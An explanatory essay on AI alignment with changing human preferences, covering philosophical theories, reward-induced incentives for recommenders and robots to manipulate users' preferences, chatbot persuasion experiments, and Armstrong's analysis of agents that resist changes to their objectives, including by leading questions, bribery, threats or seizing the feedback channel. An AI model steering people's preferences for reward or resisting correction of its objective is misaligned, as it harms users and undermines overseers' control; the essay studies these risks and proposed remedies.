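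The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs defends acting on present aims and sees no special problem in changing preferences. In his view, a person should maximise expected utility by their current beliefs and values, even if this thwarts their future self. The view allows for concern about the future, because most people currently want their later selves to be happy. It is less comfortable when someone lacks that desire. On this view, a young man who despises leisure could refuse to save for a retirement he knows he will want, and he would not be making a mistake. For an AI assistant, the view also leaves open whether the present that counts is when someone designs its objective or when it acts.

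### A committee of selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, the philosopher Pettigrew recalls spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. His current values might favour staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. He proposes treating himself as a collective of selves with different values rather than as one unified person. In his 2019 book, the collective decides by a weighted average of the selves' utilities.

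In a simple version of this for Bob, let w be the weight of his natural preferences and 1 − w the weight of the conspiracy theorist's. Each step in which the system leaves him alone is worth 10w − 100(1 − w), and each step in which it shows him a conspiracy theory is worth −100w + 100(1 − w). Leaving him alone is better if w is above about 0.65.

But if the system leaves Bob alone, the conspiracy theorist will never exist, and it is unclear why his preferences should count. If only the selves who exist in an outcome evaluate it, a step of leaving Bob alone is worth 10 whatever the weights, and the threshold falls to 0.45. With w = 0.5, the two versions of the average therefore give opposite answers. Anyone who uses the average has to decide both whether possible selves count and how much weight each self should get.

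Pettigrew's book places few strict limits on the weights, but it recommends giving more weight to selves that share more memories, beliefs and values with the present self. It also recommends giving some weight to past selves if the present self benefits from their sacrifices. This could justify different answers for Bob and Diana. Diana has been energised many times before and remains much the same person when she is, whereas Bob may lose his friends and much of what he used to believe. None of this appears in their reward tables, so the weights add information from outside the model.

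Laurie Paul was not convinced by the proposal. Her doubts about transformative experiences apply here too, because people would have to weigh values they cannot imagine having. Pettigrew, like Steele and Stefánsson, would rely on the testimony of people who have had the experience. But an expert could tell a man blind from birth that green will be his favourite colour after an operation, and he still wouldn't know what it is like to see green. For Paul, a choice based only on such reports isn't authentically one's own.

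This objection is weaker against an AI assistant that decides for someone else, because the assistant has to rely on reports anyway. But it gives people a reason to make certain decisions themselves, even if an assistant could predict better than they can which choice they would later endorse.

Carroll and colleagues think that Pettigrew has made significant progress but raise two further problems. The first is that a person who reassesses the weights at every decision may make inconsistent plans. Suppose Bob always gives his current values a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.3. While he has his natural preferences, he wants the system to leave him alone. If he becomes a conspiracy theorist anyway, the weight of his natural preferences drops to 0.3, and he now wants the system to continue influencing him. Reassessing the weights therefore leaves him as time-inconsistent as someone who follows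 only his current wishes. An AI system could avoid this by fixing the weights at the start, but privileging the starting self needs its own defence.

The second problem is that a person's values may not be separable from the weights. Bob's rating of −100 presumably already reflects what he thinks of becoming a contented conspiracy theorist. If the average then gives weight to the contented theorist's preferences, it may count the same consideration twice, or override a judgement Bob made with that future in mind.

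### What people want to want

Another way to choose between a person's successive preferences is to ask which ones the person would prefer to have. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's standard example is an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to want it. The second desire is a higher-order preference, and it seems a better guide than the craving to what the addict cares about.

Higher-order preferences could also distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. On the couch, Diana doesn't want a nudge, but she may well wish she were the kind of person who did. Bob, with his natural preferences, has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. A DR-MDP can't directly express this difference because its reward functions evaluate actions and situations, not changes from one preference to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model in this direction.

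However, higher-order preferences may not deserve more authority. Someone may want to enjoy opera only because their colleagues do. Higher-order preferences can also change. As a conspiracy theorist, Bob would probably be glad to be one and pity his former self, so his earlier and later higher-order preferences would conflict just as his ordinary ones do. The economist David George has argued that most changes affect only first-order preferences, and that one can still assess someone's welfare as long as the two levels don't change together. This is plausible for cravings and moods. But in a religious or political conversion, both levels usually change at once, and these are the cases where people disagree most about whether to respect the result.

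### How a change comes about

One can also ask whether the change itself was acceptable. Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, calls this the problem of legitimate value change. The origin of a change seems to matter to autonomy too. Pettigrew (2021) notes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that values may change because of outside forces, because of something within the person, or for no particular reason, and that theorists have hardly considered what these changes mean for autonomy.

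Some proposed tests use the person's own judgement. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggested in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges themselves better off afterwards. Bob's conversion would pass this test, because it makes him approve of it. In 2022, Pettigrew pointed out that a manipulative nudge can also cause the person to approve of it, and he proposed that the person should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it.

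Carroll and colleagues describe their "unambiguously desirable" condition as a generalisation of this test to policies with many steps. Pettigrew's version can be more permissive because he asks for the person's overall judgement, which already gives some weight to their values at other times. A tired Diana could reject the nudge based on her present mood and still approve of it overall, whereas under ParetoUD her mood alone would be enough to block it.

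Other tests depend on how a preference was produced. Deceit, manipulation and coercion seem to discredit the preferences they produce, while evidence, practice and open argument don't. This distinction fits many everyday judgements, but it is hard to say which methods should count as discrediting. A feed could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist using only true stories if they were selected carefully enough. Conversely, nobody acquires their first values by weighing arguments, and most people don't consider the values they learned as children illegitimate for that reason.

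### Standards for a role

Under all eight objectives, the system tries to satisfy some set of preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this is a mistake. In their view, people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often for a particular situation, so preferences are a poor foundation for alignment even before they change. When preferences change or conflict, it becomes unclear what being aligned with them means.

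One proposal is to align each AI system with the standards appropriate to its social role. A system with a narrow task would follow the standards for that task, and a general-purpose assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate and agree on these standards. People's stated preferences would still be evidence about the standards and about how to help a particular person, but the system would no longer try to maximise how well those preferences are satisfied.

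This explains the different answers for Bob and Diana better than any of the eight objectives. Diana presumably knew when she started using a personal trainer that encouraging reluctant clients is part of the job. Bob would not have agreed to any role that included turning people into conspiracy theorists. The reward tables leave out these roles.

The proposal doesn't require a new kind of decision model, because an objective that can depend on the history can also reward compliance with norms. For example, a trainer's objective could permit two reminders a day and none after the client has cancelled. Role standards are therefore a way to choose the objective U, which the model can't supply. They also fit the cautious optimism of Carroll and colleagues, who observe that people generally help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

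Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda and do not claim a decisive argument for it. The proposal's main weakness is that standards for the most important role, general-purpose assistant, are still new and contested. When Alice asks for fast food, a good waiter would bring it, while a good dietitian would first remind her of her plan. A friend who had promised to refuse might do so, at least once. An assistant that she uses for everything resembles all three, so the ideal of a good assistant doesn't yet determine what it should do.

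A reasonable standard might be for the assistant to remind her of the earlier request, ask whether she wants to drop it for good, and then do as she says. This is similar to building a delayed exit into a commitment, and it treats a considered change of mind differently from a craving. But it will sometimes let a craving win, and people who asked for help because they expected to give in may want something stricter. The standard could let them choose stricter terms in advance, once the people who set it have decided how far an earlier self may bind a later one.

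Standards can also drift. People's expectations of doctors have changed a great deal within a lifetime, and their expectations of AI assistants will probably change faster, partly because of how assistants behave. If people get used to assistants that flatter them, they may come to see flattery as part of good service. An assistant that followed the new standard would be following a norm that assistants had helped create, much as Bob's feed serves a taste it produced.

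## Incentives to steer or block the change

An assistant may shape what people expect of it by accident. A system that earns more reward when people want certain things also has an incentive to make them want those things, even if nobody designed it to manipulate anyone. This incentive can appear as soon as the agent's state includes people's preferences and its actions affect them.

### Why an optimiser moves preferences

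Suppose the robot's owner wants quiet. Quiet cleaning is slow and the robot never quite finishes, so a quiet day earns only 0.8, while a fast day earns 1 if she wants speed. Changing mode has no penalty. If the robot cleans badly for two days in a row, earning 0 each day, she comes to care more about a finished floor than about noise and wants speed from then on.

With γ = 0.9, serving her wish for quiet is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. Cleaning badly for two days and then serving her new wish for speed is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. A robot that maximises the real-time reward will therefore clean badly until she changes her mind.

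In the Bellman equation, changing the owner's preference is like any other action that gives up reward now to reach a state where reward is easier to earn. A robot might spend two days moving its charging station for the same reason, because every later day would then go better. The robot doesn't need an explicit model of its owner to do this. If it learns by trial and error, it only has to discover that two days of low reward tend to be followed by many days of high reward.

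Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods reward this kind of plan. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning usually count clicks or other engagement as reward. People click on what they want at that moment, so these systems implicitly maximise the real-time reward. Language models are often trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's comparisons of finished answers. This method is closer to the final reward objective, because people judge an answer after reading it. A model can then score well by giving a better answer, but also by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

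### Influence compared with what?

Saying that a system influenced someone requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues again use π₀, the policy of doing nothing. A policy π influences a person's preferences if

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π₀)

i.e. if it changes the probability of any sequence of preferences over the H steps. An objective creates an influence incentive if this is true of every policy that is optimal for it. If even one optimal policy leaves the person's preferences to develop as they would have anyway, there is no incentive.

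By this definition, blocking a change is also influence. If the owner would have tired of speed on her own but the robot keeps her interested in it, the robot has influenced her preference even though it stayed the same.

The definition also covers accidental influence. Suppose an objective rewards a system only for acting unpredictably, and random actions happen to change what people want. Every optimal policy then influences people, although the system gains nothing from the change. Other researchers say an agent has an incentive only if it could get more reward by controlling the preference. The broader definition is more useful for predicting what will happen to users, and the narrower one for understanding what training encourages.

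As with ParetoUD, the result depends on what counts as doing nothing. For a cleaning robot, it might mean staying in the dock, though the dirt could then change what the owner wants. It might also mean cleaning as last year's model did, or not being in the home at all. In an example about news and clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as inaction because a site that ranks posts by votes would probably show news by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

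They reply that designers who find it especially hard to say what inaction would be should be all the more careful about influence. This is sensible advice, but it leaves those designers without a way to measure influence.

### Long horizons make influence pay

Carroll and colleagues prove that under the real-time reward, a long enough horizon can make it optimal for the agent to influence the person's preferences. Their theorem covers a simple class of deterministic DR-MDPs with finitely many states and two possible preferences. The person changes from the first preference to the second only if the agent takes a particular action in a state it can reach, and cannot change back.

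Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step in the long run. The theorem states that if

r̄(some policy after the change) − r̄(best policy that never causes the change) > ε

for some positive ε, then every optimal policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough. The reason is that causing the change has a fixed cost, while the benefit grows with every step that follows.

Without discounting, the robot in the example loses 1.6 in reward over two days of bad cleaning, compared with serving the wish for quiet. It then gains 0.2 a day, so it breaks even after eight more days, and influence is optimal for any horizon of 11 days or longer. If a fast day earned 0.81 instead of 1, the gain would be only 0.01 a day, but influence would still be optimal for horizons of 163 days or longer, which a robot that stays in a household for years would exceed.

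Strong objections from the owner only increase the number of days needed for influence to be optimal. If she rated each badly cleaned day at −10 instead of 0, the robot would lose 21.6 at the start, and influence would be optimal over periods of 111 days or more.

The theorem's conditions are narrow. If every month the owner went back to wanting quiet, the robot would have to change her mind again each time, which might not be worthwhile. The theorem also concerns optimal policies, and a system in training may never find the plan. Discounting has a similar effect to a shorter horizon. With γ = 0.8, serving the wish for quiet is worth 4 and changing her mind is worth only 0.64 × 5 = 3.2, so the robot serves the wish for quiet.

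### Short horizons can make it pay too

A system with a short horizon will still choose clickbait, even though clickbait leaves readers disillusioned. A longer horizon can prevent this, so a short horizon is not always the safest choice.

For example, suppose a trusting reader's engagement is worth 5 for news and 8 for clickbait, but clickbait leaves the reader disillusioned, and a disillusioned reader's engagement is worth 2 for anything. A system that looks one step ahead shows clickbait because 8 is more than 5. A system that looks two steps ahead shows news, because news now and clickbait next is worth 5 + 8 = 13, while clickbait now is worth only 8 + 2 = 10. If it replans at every step with the same two-step horizon, it never shows clickbait. But if the task ends after the second step, it shows clickbait then, because the reader's later disillusionment no longer affects its reward.

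Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons, partly to avoid clickbait, and that this worked. But a longer horizon may also let a system learn to make users addicted, which takes too many steps for a short-horizon system to discover.

Even a single kind of influence can become optimal and then stop being optimal as the horizon grows. In one constructed example, leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 at every step, while influencing the person gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on.

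| Horizon | Total without influence | Total with influence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

In one example, influence is optimal only for horizons from 6 to 15. In another, it is optimal for every odd horizon and no even one. Real systems are unlikely to behave this way, but the second example rules out a general guarantee that a sufficiently long or short horizon is safe.

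A designer who knows which influence to worry about can still reduce it by adjusting the planning horizon. A shorter horizon stops the system from planning slow influence, and a longer one removes influence that later lowers the reward. No horizon helps if the harm never lowers the reward. For example, if people who become addicted to a feed keep clicking happily, a recommender rewarded for clicks has no incentive to avoid addicting them, even with a long horizon.

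### Simulated users

So far, the evidence for these incentives has been mathematical. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, an early attempt to study them with a trained recommender, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes were directions on a circle. Each user chose from a set of items with probabilities that depended on their current taste, then partly adapted that taste to what they expected to be shown. Users' choices were more predictable in some regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from users there.

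Over ten steps, a recommender trained for long-term engagement averaged a score of 7.49, compared with 5.71 for a myopic one. It scored higher by pushing users away from their original tastes and into one region. Its recommendations scored −0.08 when judged by those original tastes, compared with 1.99 for the myopic recommender's. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

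The experiment used random recommendations as a baseline to represent inaction, but these also shifted users' tastes, towards a different part of the circle.

The results show that ordinary training can find and use an incentive to influence people's preferences if there is one. They don't show how often such incentives exist, because the researchers built the simulation so that changing people's tastes would be rewarded. The researchers acknowledge that real settings may not reward this and that real people's preferences probably change in more complex ways.

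### Experiments with real users

Several experiments from 2026 measured whether conversations with chatbots change what real people want or value. They did not test for an incentive to influence people.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day trial conducted with OpenAI. Participants were randomly assigned to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, they said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human. They could choose both.

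| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All 981 participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The overall changes are small, about 0.12 standard deviations each. The difference between topics is better evidence of influence, because the trial assigned topics at random. People in the personal group had about three times the odds of choosing AI at the end compared with the non-personal group, after adjusting for their first answers. But everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial had no comparison group without it. It also analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and it recorded what people said they would choose, not whom they turned to.

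In two shorter experiments by the same team, people described an emotional experience for five minutes to either a chatbot or a stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The effect appeared whether people had originally wanted a human or an AI. However, participants also rated the chatbot as more supportive than they had expected, so some had probably corrected a belief about what chatbots can do, which isn't preference drift in the strict sense. A recommender or chatbot that earns reward from use has the same incentive to cause either kind of change.

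A change in values can also fade quickly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 US adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed text written by AI. The chatbots had instructions not to recommend a decision or promote any values. Even so, the people who talked to a chatbot gave 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations more weight to personal goals relative to social ones than the readers did. By the next task, which nobody discussed with a chatbot, the difference had almost disappeared. This looks more like a temporary shift than lasting drift, although it persisted long enough to affect an immediate decision.

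The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. When the chatbot argued for stricter judgement, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and was 7.0 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that people had not discussed in moral terms hardly changed. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, so they may not have noticed its influence.

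This study is small, and its design makes it hard to separate the chatbot's influence from the tendency of extreme ratings to move towards the middle of the scale when people rate something again. The chatbot nearly always argued towards the middle, and the comparison ratings are a poor check because they averaged 5.4, which was already near it. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this tendency as the explanation.

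Recommender systems are harder to study because the system changes along with its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign, which the paper traced to the algorithm having learned from people's behaviour during it. A lasting change in what people watch may therefore reflect what the recommender has learned about them, even if their tastes haven't changed. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes another large experiment, which altered what Netflix users saw for five weeks, with about a million users in each of eight groups. It was designed to measure the effect on people's choices, which isn't enough to tell whether their preferences changed.

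None of these experiments tested whether a system steers people because steering earned it reward in training. The chatbot that changed moral judgements did so because researchers told it to, and the value shift after neutral conversations may have been a side effect. The experiments and simulations together make it plausible that a system trained for long-term engagement would find ways to change people, but they are not direct evidence that one has done so.

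### An agent whose own objective may change

Designers may also want to change what the agent maximises, because they have found a mistake or because the agent is supposed to learn its values from people as it works. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) explains why an agent might interfere with these changes.

His example comes from a comedy sketch. An agent thinks baking cakes and killing people are equally likely to be the right thing to do. It can either bake one cake, which scores 1 if baking is right, or cause three deaths, which score 1 each if killing is right. Before acting, the agent can ask which is right, and it will adopt the answer.

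Suppose the agent judges every outcome by its present, evenly divided values. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it scores as 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, there is a 50% chance that it will go on to bake a cake, scored as 0.5, and a 50% chance that it will cause three deaths, scored as 1.5. The average is 1, so it doesn't ask. By its present values, asking only creates a risk that it will later choose the lower-scoring option. Most objectives give an agent this kind of reason to prevent their revision, much as a person may bind herself against a later change of mind.

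The obvious correction is to judge later actions by the values the agent will have by then. Asking is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks. But if it has already worked out that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth only 1, because it will bake one cake and value nothing else. Staying ignorant is still worth 1.5, so again it doesn't ask. If it could bake three cakes or cause one death instead, asking would be worth 3, and it would give up as much as 1.5 to get the answer.

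An agent that uses its present objective to choose actions tries to keep that objective, while an agent rewarded by its future objective tries to acquire one that is easy to satisfy. If such an agent learns its objective by asking people, it could ask when they are tired, choose whom to ask, or use leading questions. In more extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten them, or take over the channel they answer through and supply the answers itself. A robot that learns its objective from its owner also has an incentive to change her mind, since that is one way to get an easier objective.

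Armstrong proposes a condition that would remove the incentive. No action may change the probability that the agent expects to assign to any set of values:

E[ P(u is correct) after action a ] = P(u is correct) now

Bayesian beliefs about facts work this way. Someone who is certain that tomorrow's evidence will convince them should be convinced today. Likewise, an agent that knows the answer will be "cake" should already value only cake, so it would gain nothing by avoiding the question.

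This condition is not enough. An agent might not know which option is easy, but expect to hear that the right option is the hard one. Cake and death each remain 50% likely to be right, so the condition holds, but the agent's expected score drops from 1.5 to 1, and it would rather not hear the news. Armstrong therefore also requires the condition to hold given any fact. He doesn't know how to build such an agent in general, and he suspects the stronger condition may be too strict to be useful.

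### Paying the agent to accept a change

Armstrong's more practical proposal is to compensate the agent. When its designers replace objective u with objective v, the agent receives

v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change fails)

The second term subtracts what the agent expects to earn from v, and the third adds what it would have expected to earn from keeping u. The signal that triggers the change passes through a random process with a tiny chance of blocking it permanently, so that the third term is well defined.

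For example, a robot that expects 10 from serving speed and 8 from serving quiet would receive an extra 2 when its designers switch it to quiet. If it expected 15 from quiet, it would lose 5. It expects a total of 10 either way, so it has no reason to prevent the switch or bring it about. Armstrong proves that, if the agent can earn only a limited amount, it acts purely for the old objective u before the change and purely for the new objective v afterwards.

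The same idea could apply when the owner's preference changes. If the robot cleaned badly for two days to make her want speed, the compensation would then reduce its expected future value from 10 to 8. This would lower the plan's value from 8.1 to 0.81 × 8 = 6.48, below the 8 the robot gets for serving her wish for quiet.

The main objection to indifference is that the agent gives no weight to its later objective. If designers are about to switch the robot from speed to quiet, it will wreck its quiet brushes today for the slightest gain in speed. It also has no reason to protect the mechanism that changes its objective, and it might build helpers without such a mechanism. Armstrong replies that indifference requires sacrificing the later objective, because an agent that saved anything for that objective would not be indifferent to it. He accepts that this may be undesirable, and he thinks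 a small adjustment might solve the other problems. Designers could also add a reward for learning new values. This would upset the exact balance that makes the agent indifferent, but they could calculate by how much.

### Ignoring effects that run through the preference

The robot's actions affect its reward by changing the floor, and they may also affect it by changing what the owner wants from a clean floor. A path-specific objective counts only the first effect. The designer trains the robot as if the owner's preferences would develop in the same way whatever it did. Under this objective, two days of bad cleaning lose 1.6 in reward and gain nothing, so the robot has no reason to try them. Unlike a ban on influence, this doesn't stop the robot from changing the owner's preferences by accident.

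Carroll and colleagues explain that proposals of this kind, including one by Farquhar and colleagues in 2022, rest on the assumption that accidental influence is usually less harmful than influence that earns reward. The assumption is plausible because accidental influence isn't the result of a search for whatever changes people most effectively, but it fails in Farquhar and colleagues' own simulated recommender.

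Removing an agent's incentive to change people for gain also removes its incentive to avoid changing them for the worse. For example, the harm from clickbait comes entirely from readers' disillusionment, which is an effect through θ. If the objective ignores such effects, only the higher engagement at the moment of the click counts, so the agent always chooses clickbait.

A defender can reply that designers could add a separate safeguard against known side effects such as disillusionment, and that a system that harms people by accident is easier to correct than one that is rewarded for the harm. This seems right for clickbait, which designers already know about, but it is less reassuring for side effects nobody has noticed.

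### Penalising shifts

Designers can instead leave the effects of θ in the objective and penalize the system for causing them. In the 2022 simulations, Carroll and colleagues added two terms to engagement. One scores each recommendation by the user's initial tastes, and the other by the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations. A system that shifts users' tastes far from both loses reward even if users click more. The table gives the average totals over ten steps for recommenders trained with a long horizon.

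| Tastes used to judge the recommendations | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The user's current tastes (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty kept users' tastes much closer to both reference points, as intended. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30%, which a company whose revenue depends on engagement would be unlikely to overlook.

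A real platform can't observe tastes directly, so it would have to compute the penalty with a learned model of its users. When the researchers tested this, a recommender trained without the penalty on simulated users from such a model had a true total of 3.36 across the three scores, but the model estimated 7.17. For a recommender trained with the penalty, the true total was 15.52 and the estimate was 15.15. The model ranked the two correctly but greatly overestimated the score of the harmful one, where accuracy matters most for a safety check. It also relied on knowing how tastes lead to choices, although moderate errors in that assumption made its predictions only slightly worse.

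A more basic objection is that the penalty applies to any departure from the reference tastes, whether or not it is harmful. A system is penalised just as much for leading a user to discover a love of chess as for making one angrier and more predictable. The researchers accept that their list of safe changes is incomplete and that harmless systems will sometimes be penalised. They reply that ordinary recommenders implicitly apply no penalty for changing people, which is also a judgement, and a less cautious one. They present the two reference points as a hedge and a reason to investigate further, not as a definition of what is good for users.

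Kanwal and Tran go further and reject neutrality as a goal. In their view, influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so designers should govern it instead of trying to eliminate it. A penalty fits this view better than a strict ban because designers can set its weight lower for a tutor or a therapy chatbot than for a news feed. But the weight applies to all preference changes equally, so lowering it to let a tutor interest a pupil in chess also reduces the penalty for making the pupil dependent on the tutor.
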